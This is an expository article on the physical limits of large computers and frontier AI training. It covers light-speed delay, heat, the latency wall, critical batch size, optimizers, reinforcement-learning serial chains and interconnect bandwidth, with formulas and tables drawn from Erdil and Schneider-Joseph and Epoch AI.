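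Anders Sandberg (1999) reviewed the physical limits on planet-sized computers, sometimes called "Jupiter brains", in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. He concluded that as components get faster, a system has to become smaller to avoid excessive delays, until its parts can't be packed any more densely. Beyond that point, its builders have to accept longer delays and organise the machine to cope with them, for example by dividing it into modules that work mostly on their own.

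Gravity limits the size of a solid machine as well. Sandberg estimated how large a ball of diamond could be before its own weight crushed it. The pressure at the centre of a ball with constant density ρ and radius R is

P = (2π/3) × G × ρ² × R²

where G is the gravitational constant. The bonds between carbon atoms give way when the work of pushing two atoms together equals the energy of the bond:

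P = bond energy / (bond length)³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules / (1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m)³ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ newtons per m²

Setting the two pressures equal gives a maximum radius of about 9,760 km, one and a half times the Earth's. A moon-sized machine would be well within this limit. Halving the density doubles the maximum radius and quadruples the mass, so a less dense machine can contain more computing material, but signals take longer to cross it. The limit doesn't apply to a swarm of separate machines, because they don't carry one another's weight. A swarm is also easier to cool than a solid ball, but its signals have farther to travel.

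Cannell reaches a stronger conclusion by considering delay as a fast electronic mind would experience it. He supposes that circuits modelled on the brain could run a million times faster than it does, so the mind would experience a year about every thirty seconds. Light would travel only 300 metres per subjective second. The mind could hold a real-time conversation only with others in the same building, and a message to a distant website would take a day or two of subjective time.

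He argues that at a billion-fold speed-up, the core of a unified mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer's case. The post gives the speed of light for this mind as 300 cm per subjective second and 3 cm per clock cycle. Both figures are ten times too large, since light covers 30 cm in a nanosecond and 3 mm in one cycle of the 100 GHz clock he assumes, and correcting them strengthens his argument.

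Applying the same speed-ups to Veedrac's calculation quickly shrinks the computer below the size of the moon. Each row gives the distance a signal travels one way in 5 milliseconds of the machine's subjective time.

| Speed relative to the brain | Exchanges per second | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200 | 1,500 km |
| 1,000 times | 200,000 | 1.5 km |
| 1 million times | 200 million | 1.5 m |
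| 1 billion times | 200 billion | 1.5 mm |

Cannell and Veedrac agree about the physics but disagree about what the machine is for. Veedrac asks when a machine becomes worse than a brain, while Cannell asks how large it can be if it makes full use of electronic speed. Cannell's fastest cases are remote possibilities, and he acknowledges that packing so much computation into so little space would make heat a severe problem. He also allows that a mind could keep a larger store of knowledge farther away if it can accept some delay in reaching it. His argument is mainly about a single, tightly unified mind, so it does not count against a huge site that runs many separate ones.

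A reader of his post suggested that an electronic mind could simply avoid the problem by running more slowly whenever it needs to. The reader was thinking of journeys between stars, but a large computer could do the same. It would then give up the speed that made electronics attractive, and extra size doesn't always make up for lost speed. *Superintelligence 5* compares one person searching the internet at ten times normal speed with ten people searching at once. The fast searcher finds a fact ten times sooner, while the group may be only slightly quicker than one person at normal speed. Adding parts to a computer helps most when the task divides easily among them.

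### The distance to memory

Delay also grows with the amount of memory a machine has, because the memory takes up space. Suppose that each memory cell has a volume v and that a processor sits in the middle. The most compact arrangement of N cells is a ball, so

(4/3)πR³ = N × v, which gives R = (3Nv / 4π)^(1/3)

If N cells of equal size fill a sphere of radius R, the average distance from the centre to a cell is three quarters of R, which grows in proportion to N^(1/3). Any other shape would put the cells farther away on average. With a thousand times as many cells, the average signal therefore has to travel at least ten times as far. Making the cells smaller reduces the distance but does not change how fast it grows with N.

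Heat makes the growth steeper. If each cell gives off p watts, and each square metre of the outer surface can shed at most q watts, then

N × p ≤ 4πR² × q, which gives R ≥ (Np / 4πq)^(1/2)

The radius now grows as N^(1/2), so a thousand times as many cells means about 32 times the distance. The cells need gaps between them, or the middle will overheat. Pumping water through the machine raises q considerably, but the water has to enter and leave through the surface, so the radius still grows as the square root of N if the water's speed and temperature rise stay fixed. If the cells are mostly idle, they give off little heat, and the radius can grow as the cube root of N for longer. The width of a single-floor machine grows as the square root of N from the start, because its area grows with the square of its width.

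Almost all of a moon-sized computer's size, and therefore almost all of its signal delay, would come from the need to stay cool. A black surface at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts per square metre into space. Ignoring sunlight, a surface as large as the moon's would radiate 1.7 × 10¹⁶ watts, the heat given off by about 25 trillion H100 accelerators at 700 watts each. If each took up a litre, they would all fit into a ball less than 2 km in radius. Spread evenly through a sphere the size of the moon, which has enough surface to radiate their heat, they would be nearly 100 metres apart.

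These formulas give the average distance to all the memory, but a well-designed program uses nearby cells far more often than distant ones. The order of a neural network's calculations is also known in advance, so the system can fairly easily fetch distant data before it needs them. The growth laws matter most when a processor can't predict which data it will need next, or when a result has to combine information from the whole machine.

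### Size against exchanges per second

The speed of light sets no maximum size for a computer. It limits size and speed together:

width × exchanges per second ≤ 300,000 km per second

An exchange here means a one-way message that must cross the full width of the machine before the next one can start. Signals travel at no more than 300,000 km per second in empty space and 200,000 km per second in fibre. In empty space, the machine can be at most 1,500 km wide at 200 exchanges per second, and 300 metres wide at a million per second.

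Current systems can already generate tokens fast enough for the speed of light to matter. The Cerebras system that generates 4,400 tokens per second for one user spends about 230 microseconds on each token, and light travels 68 km in that time. If a model running at that speed had 100 layers, and each had to send its output across the whole machine, the machine could be no more than about 700 metres wide, even if the arithmetic took no time.

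The limit applies only to exchanges that have to wait for one another. A long fibre can carry many messages at once, and a computer can do other work until they arrive. Veedrac's estimate of 10 milliseconds for 1,000 layers assumes that none of the delay overlaps with other work. With enough independent work to do during the delays, a cluster spread across a continent could perform as many operations per second as one in a single building.

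Veedrac is therefore right that a computer doesn't stop working when it reaches a certain size, but wrong to suggest that delay can be ignored until the computer is as large as the moon. A training run can process other parts of the same batch during some of the waiting time, but it can't start a new step until it has updated the weights. The more steps it has to complete before its deadline, the closer together its accelerators have to be.

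## How serial steps shrink the distance a training run can span

The layers within a training step have to run in order, and so do the steps themselves. Splitting each multiplication across more accelerators can make it faster, but even a tiny multiplication takes a few microseconds to set up and finish, and its result takes time to reach the next accelerator. Once these minimum delays make up the whole run, adding accelerators can't shorten it.

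In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a training run can get before delays prevent extra accelerators from speeding it up. Extra accelerators still add some speed when a cluster is short of bandwidth, because each one brings its own connections. Once delays are the limit, doubling the number of accelerators just halves their utilization.

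### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a model as a stack of L blocks, each with two matrix multiplications. The forward pass therefore has 2L multiplications in a row. The backward pass has 4L, but half of them calculate gradients for the weights, which no other layer is waiting for, so other accelerators can do them at the same time. That leaves 4L multiplications in a row per step. If each takes at least a time t_L, including the exchange of its result, and the run processes D tokens in batches of b, then

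length of run ≥ 4 × L × t_L × (D / b)

Larger models also need more tokens. According to the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers derived in 2022, a developer gets the best model from a given amount of compute by using about 20 tokens per weight. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a model with N weights needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Putting D = 20N into the first formula gives the largest model that a developer can train in the time available:

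N ≤ b × length of run / (80 × L × t_L)

With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks, three months and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest model has about 430 trillion weights, and training it takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run would have about two billion steps of less than 4 milliseconds each. This limit, called the latency wall, is about 40,000 times Grok 4's training compute. Training runs would reach it in about seven years if their compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year.

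A training run at the latency limit would leave most of its hardware idle. To keep every stage of a pipeline busy, a developer has to split each batch into at least 2L pieces. Each accelerator then does six multiplications per piece, or 12L per step instead of 4L. Because each step takes three times as long, the largest possible model shrinks to a third of its size and the largest possible run to a ninth, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. On ordinary networks, limited bandwidth would lower utilization well before runs reached that size.

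The ceiling depends on the square of each of its four inputs, so doubling the batch size quadruples it. If all four inputs were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the ceiling would be wrong by a factor of 256. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust it only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 estimated a similar range, 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP, but it used different assumptions whose effects nearly cancel, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The study counted eight successive multiplications per layer, because a real language model has four in each direction, and assumed that each takes 13.7 microseconds within a server. It also assumed that models get deeper as they grow, which implies about 830 layers at the ceiling. These assumptions make a step nearly 30 times as long, but the study also allowed batches of 60 million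 tokens and a run of nine months, which together contribute a factor of 45 in the other direction. The resulting ceiling is 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. If the exchanges have to pass between servers, each multiplication takes about 50 microseconds and the ceiling drops to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### What the nine microseconds consist of

Half of the 9 microseconds was measured. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications of different sizes on an A100 with Nvidia's standard software, and none took less than about 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices. The chip needs that long to launch the program, fetch the numbers from memory and finish. The other half allows for network delay. A single message over InfiniBand, a common type of cluster network, takes about 1 microsecond, while an all-reduce among the eight GPUs in a server takes about 10.

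Light's travel time accounts for very little of this, since a signal crosses 100 metres of fibre in half a microsecond. The wall comes mostly from overheads in chips, software and switches. For now, these overheads barely matter. A typical multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model, took about a millisecond on A100s, more than 100 times as long as the overheads.

A tenfold cut in the delay, to 0.9 microseconds, would raise the ceiling a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this is about the shortest delay that anything like present technology could achieve, because it is only several times as long as one access to a chip's main memory. Cable length would then start to matter, since a signal covers 180 metres of fibre in that time. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, delay has improved less since 2017 than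 any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

Some evidence suggests that compact machines can have shorter delays. The Cerebras system that takes 230 microseconds per token would have time for only 25 delays of 9 microseconds, enough for about a dozen blocks, and a model with 120 billion weights has many more. Its delays must therefore be shorter, unless it produces several tokens per pass. But it runs a finished model on three wafers, while a training cluster has to coordinate far more hardware. Software can also shorten delays in training clusters. Epoch AI reports that Meta modified Nvidia's communications library to train Llama 3.1 and claims to have saved tens of microseconds in some exchanges.

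### The distance left for signals

Signals in fibre travel 200,000 km per second, so they can cover at most about 152,000 km during a training step of 0.76 seconds. All the trips that must happen one after another in that step have to fit within this total, so the more trips a step requires, the less distance the machine can span.

The table applies the baseline assumptions (90 days, 4 million tokens per batch and 100 blocks) to training runs of three sizes. In the fourth column, each of the 400 multiplications in a step waits for a signal to cross the whole machine, as it would if tensor parallelism spanned the machine. In the last column, each site holds a complete copy of the model, and the sites exchange only gradients and updated weights. If each site updates part of the weights, the gradients travel one way and the new weights come back, making one round trip per step.

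| Size of run (FLOP) | Steps | Time per step | Greatest path if every multiplication crosses the machine | Greatest distance between sites with one round trip per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10 million | 0.76 s | 380 km | 76,000 km |
| 10²⁸ | 46 million | 0.17 s | 85 km | 17,000 km |
| 2 × 10³¹ | 2 billion | 3.8 ms | 1.9 km | 380 km |

These distances are upper limits because they leave no time for arithmetic. This matters most in the bottom row, where overheads of 9 microseconds per multiplication take up 3.6 of the 3.8 milliseconds. The remaining time would allow about 100 metres of fibre per multiplication, or about 20 km between sites. In the smaller runs, the overheads are negligible, but arithmetic takes significant time. A developer willing to spend a tenth of each step waiting for another site could place the sites 7,600 km apart for a run of Grok 4's size and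 1,700 km for one of 10²⁸ FLOP.

Delay alone therefore doesn't stop a developer from training a model of Grok 4's size across two continents, provided the connection can carry the gradients fast enough. Methods that synchronize less often than every step would allow even greater distances. But nobody could run tensor parallelism across an ocean at anything like this speed.

Veedrac's grid of tiles could be wider than the fourth column suggests. If successive layers occupy neighbouring tiles, signals travel roughly the width of the machine only once in each direction per step. The tighter limit applies only to the patch of tiles that shares a single layer. For a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, that patch could be up to 85 km wide, far more than any builder would need.

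### The essay's ten milliseconds

Veedrac's 10 milliseconds of extra delay for 1,000 layers is harmless in a single pass, but at 10 milliseconds per step it adds a little more than a day over the 10 million steps of a run like Grok 4's. Over the two billion steps of a run at the wall, it adds 230 days to a run meant to last 90. The backward pass doubles both figures.

The moon-sized computer would be more limited. If each of the 400 multiplications in a step had to wait 5 milliseconds for a signal to cross 1,500 km, a step would take 2 seconds, and the computer could complete only 3.9 million steps in 90 days. By the formulas above, its largest possible training run would use about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh of Grok 4's training compute. If it kept each copy of the model in one place and made only one round trip per step, the limit would be 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. So a computer that size could train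 very large models only if most of its communication stayed local.

Both calculations assume batches of 4 million tokens. With batches of 100 million, a run at the wall would need only about 80 million steps, and Veedrac's 10 milliseconds per step would add up to nine days instead of 230. Batch size matters more than any other input because developers can choose it and may be able to increase it greatly.

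### How large a batch can get

Each token gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which the weights should move, and averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. OpenAI researchers led by Sam McCandlish proposed a formula for the benefit in 2018, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph adopt:

progress per step = greatest possible progress / (1 + b_noise / b)

Here b_noise measures how noisy the gradients are. If the batch is much smaller than b_noise, doubling it nearly doubles the progress of each step, so the run needs about half as many steps. If the batch is much larger, the gradient estimate is already precise and extra tokens add almost nothing. At the critical batch size, b equals b_noise and each step makes half the greatest possible progress. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains that this differs from the optimal batch size, which gives the best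 final model. Forecasters sometimes treat the two as equivalent.

Better models can be trained with larger batches, because when a model is nearly right, it takes many examples to tell which way to adjust it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture that the critical batch size grows in inverse proportion to the error that training can still remove. By the Chinchilla results, that error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so a millionfold increase in compute would allow batches ten times as large. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that batch size grows much faster, roughly as the cube root of compute, which would allow batches 100 times as large. Many of its models trained on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so the result may not hold for models that follow the rule.

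Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured the growth of the critical batch size directly in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights with many batch sizes and counted the steps each run needed to reach a target error. They defined the critical batch size as the point where a run needs 20% more steps than it would if larger batches still gave their full benefit. When they increased the number of tokens in proportion to the number of weights, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47 power of the number of weights. Compute then grows as the square of the number of weights, so the critical batch size grows as about the 0.23 power of compute, which is between the two earlier figures.

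Nearly all of this growth came from the number of tokens. When Zhang and colleagues made models larger but kept the data fixed, the critical batch size hardly changed. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) similarly reports that the relation between batch size and steps depends on the token budget but barely on the model's size. The critical batch size also rises during a run, according to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), so a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them as the model improves.

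In tokens, the law of Zhang and colleagues is

critical batch size ≈ 17.75 × D^0.47

as Epoch AI quotes it. A run of Grok 4's size that followed the Chinchilla rule would use 41 trillion tokens and could have batches of about 44 million. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) applies the same law with a constant of 22.91, which would give 57 million. Either number is more than ten times the baseline assumption and close to the 60 million tokens that Epoch AI cites as the rumoured batch size of GPT-4. But it extends the law to more than a thousand times as many tokens as the largest model in the experiments would need under the Chinchilla rule.

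A newer small-scale test found a larger critical batch size than the law predicts. With 10.4 billion training tokens, the law gives a critical batch size of about 0.9 million tokens. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the error stayed within 0.004 as batches grew from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, so all of these batches were below the critical size by that paper's criterion. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different definitions of critical batch size and different training methods.

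### Optimizers for larger batches

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, also affects how large a batch can usefully be. The standard optimizer, AdamW, adjusts the size of each weight's change separately. Two newer ones, Muon and SOAP, treat each matrix of weights as a whole. Muon evens out the update's strength across directions so that a few don't dominate. SOAP measures how the gradients in a matrix's rows and columns vary together, then applies an adjustment like AdamW's along those patterns.

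*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, Muon and SOAP at Nvidia on models with up to 72 billion weights. Muon and SOAP maintained quality with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. At first, SOAP's error jumped suddenly at large batch sizes because its record of patterns in the gradients was out of date. Updating that record at every step and estimating it more accurately removed the jumps.

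Batches of 100 million tokens would raise the baseline ceiling 625-fold, to about 10³⁴ FLOP. This is the best evidence so far that the baseline is too pessimistic, though it comes from models far smaller than those that would approach the ceiling. Results from smaller experiments conflict on whether Muon keeps its advantage as batches grow. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), AdamW needed more tokens than Muon to train a model with a billion weights, and the gap did not close at large batch sizes. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), which used a model with 320 million weights, the gap narrowed at the largest batches.

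Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, looked for the limit of this approach. They trained models of up to 150 million weights with Gauss–Newton, a method that accounts for how changes to any two weights interact. With very large batches, it reached a target error in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP. A simpler version of Gauss–Newton that ignores interactions between layers took 78 steps.

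Those 54 steps would not shorten a training run by the same factor. Abreu and colleagues found each update by running many small steps of Muon, one after another, on a simplified copy of the problem, and accelerators would have to wait for these inner steps as they do for ordinary ones. The experiment shows that a large batch contains much more useful information than present optimizers extract, but nobody has yet extracted it with a short chain of operations. Abreu and colleagues present the method as a tool for analysis because it requires too much computation for practical use.

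### Depth against width

A model with fewer, wider layers needs fewer multiplications in a row. If a developer could halve the number of layers without making the model worse, the ceiling would rise fourfold.

Little research has tested how deep a large model needs to be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a curve to the models in the Chinchilla study:

L ≈ 3.67 × (N / 1 million)^0.27

The curve gives 96 layers for a model of GPT-3's size, exactly the number GPT-3 has, and nearly 800 for the 430 trillion weights at the wall. A model 1,000 times larger would be about 6.5 times as deep, somewhat less than the factor of ten that Veedrac assumed for the grid of tiles. However, the curve describes the shapes developers chose, and the Chinchilla researchers never tested whether others would have worked as well.

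The baseline keeps 100 blocks and 4 million tokens even for enormous models because the ceiling depends only on the ratio of batch size to depth, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect both to grow at about the same rate. If they don't, the ceiling moves a long way. Let α be the exponent by which the batch size grows with compute, minus the exponent for depth. Starting from a run of T₀ = 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the size of GPT-3's, their general formula reduces to

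ceiling = T₀ × (2 × 10³¹ / T₀)^(1 / (1 − 2α))

| Growth of batch size | Growth of depth | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Compute^0.135 | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Same as depth (baseline) | Same as batch size | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Compute^(1/6), the theoretical conjecture | Compute^0.135 | 7 × 10³¹ |
| Compute^0.235, from Zhang and colleagues | Compute^0.135 | 2 × 10³³ |
| Compute^0.33, from DeepSeek | Compute^0.135 | 3 × 10³⁶ |
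| Compute^(1/6) | None | 2 × 10³⁵ |

The range covers nearly seven orders of magnitude, entirely because of differences between plausible growth rates. The wall stops mattering at the upper end because, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note, a run of 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

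Epoch AI considers larger batches a likelier way past the limit than shallower models. It reports that researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss of performance, which hints that some depth is unnecessary. But that doesn't show a model would learn as well without those layers from the start. Making a model wider instead of deeper should not lower its critical batch size, since Zhang and colleagues found that the two changes had the same effect on it.

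### Sparse models and longer runs

Many large models are now sparse, meaning that each layer contains alternative sets of weights, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A sparse model has more weights than a dense one that does the same arithmetic per token. If it also needs 20 tokens per weight, then at a fixed batch size it needs more steps, and the ceiling falls in proportion to the sparsity factor, which is the ratio of total weights to those each token uses. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that batch size grows as the square root of this factor, which would exactly offset the fall. They found no good evidence on how many tokens a sparse model needs or how large its batches can be.

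The experts should tolerate larger batches. If a layer sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, the average expert processes only 3% of the batch. Khona and colleagues point out that a batch of 100 million tokens then gives each expert about 3 million. The parts of the model that process every token still receive the full batch, so they limit how large it can be. Those parts often hold less than a tenth of the weights.

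Training for longer also raises the ceiling. A nine-month run, about the longest that makes economic sense, would have a ceiling nine times as high as a three-month run. Training on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends lowers the ceiling, because it adds steps without making the model larger. Llama 3.1 405B used about 40 tokens per weight, judging by its size and compute, and at that ratio the ceiling is half as high. Training on fewer tokens than the rule recommends would take fewer steps, but Epoch AI thinks this implausible because developers would get a worse model for the same compute.

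### Answers written one token at a time

The estimates of the wall cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text and the cluster can process all of a text's tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, the model writes its own answers. A program or another model scores them, and the developer's system adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each token in an answer depends on the ones before it, so the forward passes, one per token, have to run in order.

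If the system waits for all the answers before it updates the weights, then

length of run ≥ updates × tokens in the longest answer × 2 × L × t_L

With 100 blocks and 9 microseconds, each token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds. An answer of 100,000 tokens, including the model's written reasoning, then takes three minutes, and 10,000 updates take 21 days. With answers of a million tokens, the updates would take about 208 days. These inputs are only illustrative, but none of them depends directly on the total compute of the run. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could therefore run out of time at a far smaller size than 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Having the model write more answers in parallel gives each update more information but doesn't shorten the longest answer. Any time a task spends running a program or waiting for a website also adds to the chain.

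Developers can shorten the wait by having a small, fast model predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. They can also update the weights while the longest answers are still being generated, which keeps the accelerators busy. Some of the training data then comes from a slightly outdated version of the model, and if that version is too old, the updates may push the weights in the wrong direction.

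Reinforcement learning limits distances within a copy of the model much more than distances between copies. Fitting 10,000 updates with answers of 100,000 tokens into 90 days leaves 39 microseconds for each multiplication. A signal can travel about 8 km through fibre in that time, whereas the equivalent distance for pretraining at Grok 4's size is 380 km. The machine that runs one copy therefore has to be compact, which is easy when a copy fits into a few racks. Different copies need to exchange only finished answers and new weights, about once every 13 minutes in this example, so the delay between them would hardly matter even if they were on opposite sides of the Earth.

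## How much data can be moved between chips

A growing cluster runs short of bandwidth long before it reaches the latency wall, but the shortage only makes it less efficient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that once bandwidth is the limit, utilization is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of accelerators. With the cube root, a cluster with eight times as many accelerators runs at half the utilization, so it is still four times as fast.

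### Keeping one chip busy

A shortage of bandwidth can start inside a single accelerator. To multiply two matrices, the chip has to read both from its memory and write the result back. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates (MACs) per second on 8-bit numbers, where one MAC is a multiplication and an addition, or 2 FLOP. Its memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second. To keep all the chip's arithmetic units busy, a calculation therefore has to perform at least about 299 MACs for each byte it moves, a ratio called its arithmetic intensity.

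Large matrices make this easier. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of s takes s³ MACs, but the chip moves only 3s² numbers, two matrices in and one out. With one byte per number,

arithmetic intensity = s³ / 3s² = s / 3

so the sides have to be about 900 to keep an H100 busy. With sides of 450, it would be busy at most half the time. The answer is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip then calculates half as fast and each number takes up two bytes.

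### Why splitting the work adds traffic

A matrix multiplication can be pictured as a box whose length and width are the dimensions of the weight matrix and whose height is the number of tokens. The volume of the box is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), and three of its faces are the matrices that the chip has to read or write. If N chips divide the box, the total volume stays the same, but every cut adds faces and therefore more data to move. Dividing a cube into N smaller cubes multiplies the total data moved by the cube root of N, so 64 chips move four times as much data as one chip would, and 1,000 chips move ten times as much.

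The direction of the cuts also affects how much data must move. Slicing the same cube into 64 thin slabs would multiply the data by 22. This is one reason developers mix methods of parallelism. Data parallelism cuts the box along its height, and tensor parallelism cuts it along its length and width. Chips on either side of a cut often have to combine partial results in an all-reduce. Each chip then receives about two numbers for every number in the result, however many chips take part. They can pass these numbers around a ring of neighbours, which suits Veedrac's grid. A longer ring adds delay but doesn't need faster links.

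Past training runs had bandwidth to spare. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each GPU that trained Falcon-180B performed matrix multiplications of about 12,288 × 6,144 × 2,048. That amounts to 1,365 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per number moved, more than four times what an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Larger runs have less spare bandwidth because pipeline parallelism splits each batch into pieces, which shrinks one dimension of the multiplications. With 100 stages and at least 200 pieces per batch, each accelerator must reread its share of the weights for every piece.

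### Where utilization starts to fall

Connections between servers are much slower than memory, so they set a stricter minimum. Suppose that a server holds a square block, with sides of d', from each of the two weight matrices in a layer, and processes b' tokens at a time. The forward and backward passes take six multiplications, or 6d'²b' MACs. The server also takes part in four all-reduces, in which it receives 8d'b' numbers. The network keeps up with the arithmetic when

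6d'²b' / C = 8d'b' / B, which gives d' = 4C / (3B)

Here C is the number of MACs the server performs per second, and B is how many numbers it can receive per second from other servers. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, performs 3.96 × 10¹⁵ MACs per second on 16-bit numbers and can receive 2 × 10¹¹ numbers per second, so

d' = (4 × 3.96 × 10¹⁵) / (3 × 2 × 10¹¹) = 26,400

A block of this size has about 700 million weights. The large matrices in Falcon-180B have only about 600 million each, so two servers could not have shared one efficiently. This is why developers have usually kept tensor parallelism inside a server, where Nvidia's NVLink connections are much faster.

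Memory bandwidth sets the minimum for b', the number of tokens in each piece of the batch. For each piece, the server has to read and rewrite a running total of the gradient for every weight it holds. This takes longer than the arithmetic unless the piece has at least 591 tokens.

Together, the two minimums limit how many servers can work efficiently on one batch. For example, a model might have 13 trillion weights, with the same 100 blocks and batches of 4 million tokens that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use for the latency wall. Each batch would be large enough for about 34 copies of the model, each with 100 pipeline stages of 93 servers. That makes about 316,000 servers, or 2.5 million H100s, which could perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days at full speed. A larger run in the same time would need more servers, and each would get too little work per exchange.

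A full simulation gave the same threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for sparse models. The threshold in the simulation is the amount of training compute at which utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The lower figure is 40 times Grok 4's training compute, and training runs will reach it between late 2027 and early 2028 if they keep growing four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4.

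Combining the two conditions shows what the threshold depends on:

largest efficient run ∝ (batch size / number of blocks)² × B⁴ × M² / C⁴

where M is the memory bandwidth. With so many high powers, the estimate is reliable only to within an order of magnitude or two. The formula also has a surprising consequence, which is that faster arithmetic alone lowers the threshold. An H100 server has about three times the arithmetic speed of the A100 server before it but only about twice the bandwidth, so its threshold is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁸. The newer server is still faster at any size of run, but it starts to waste part of its speed sooner.

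Larger batches would help with bandwidth as much as they do with latency. Epoch AI reports that the threshold rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP if the critical batch size follows Zhang and colleagues' growth law.

Faster links between servers have a similar effect. Nvidia also sold H100 servers joined by NVLink, which have 4.5 times the bandwidth between them. This shrinks the minimum block to sides of 5,900, small enough for a server to keep its weights and gradients in SRAM. Because the server no longer has to fetch them from main memory for each piece, a piece can have as few as 16 tokens. Bandwidth would not lower utilization until about 10³⁴ FLOP, but latency starts to lower it at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

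Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated hypothetical improvements to the H100:

| Hardware | Threshold for dense models (FLOP) | Threshold for sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and delays ten times shorter | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

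For dense models, the first improvement alone raises the threshold fivefold and the second twentyfold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold.

### Racks that work as one machine

Nvidia has since enlarged the group of accelerators that NVLink joins, called a high-speed domain, from 8 in a server to 72 in a rack. Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024), in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, give the specifications of the Blackwell version. The rack performs 720 × 10¹⁵ dense 4-bit FLOP per second, which corresponds to about 9 × 10¹⁶ MACs on 16-bit numbers. Each accelerator has an 800-gigabit connection to other racks, so the rack can receive 3.6 × 10¹² 16-bit numbers per second. Treating the whole rack as one server gives

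d' = (4 × 9 × 10¹⁶) / (3 × 3.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 33,300

The minimum block is larger than for an H100 server, but 72 accelerators share it instead of 8. With about 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each accelerator, the threshold rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Most of the increase comes from the larger domain, because the threshold grows with the square of the number of accelerators in it.

The true threshold is probably lower, since this calculation ignores latency. The simulation of H100s with NVLink speed everywhere included latency and gave 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A fair estimate for 2025 racks is therefore around 10³⁰ FLOP, which training runs would reach in 2030 or 2031 at their recent growth rate.

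The threshold could change greatly with the precision of the numbers. If the accelerators calculate with 4-bit numbers but still exchange and store 16-bit ones, C quadruples while B and M stay the same, and the threshold falls 256-fold, to about 10²⁸ FLOP. Training would be no slower than before, but much of the extra speed of 4-bit arithmetic would go unused.

The effect of Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip generation, depends on the network that buyers install. If Rubin has twice Blackwell's 16-bit arithmetic speed and 2.8 times its memory bandwidth, doubling the bandwidth between racks as well would raise the threshold set by bandwidth almost eightfold and make latency the tighter limit. Under the same assumptions, keeping the old network would halve the threshold set by bandwidth.

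Nvidia's NVL576 will join eight racks of 72 Rubin Ultra accelerators into a single, larger domain, according to *鬼故事退散…輝達光通訊夥伴CPO量產如期推進 粉碎市場傳聞* on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*. The formulas suggest that this would bring only a modest benefit for training dense models. A block shared by 72 accelerators needs links inside the domain that are about √72, or 8.5, times as fast as the links leaving it. In the Blackwell rack they are nine times as fast, so the two speeds are already well matched. At the same link speeds, a domain of 576 would raise the threshold by only about a quarter.

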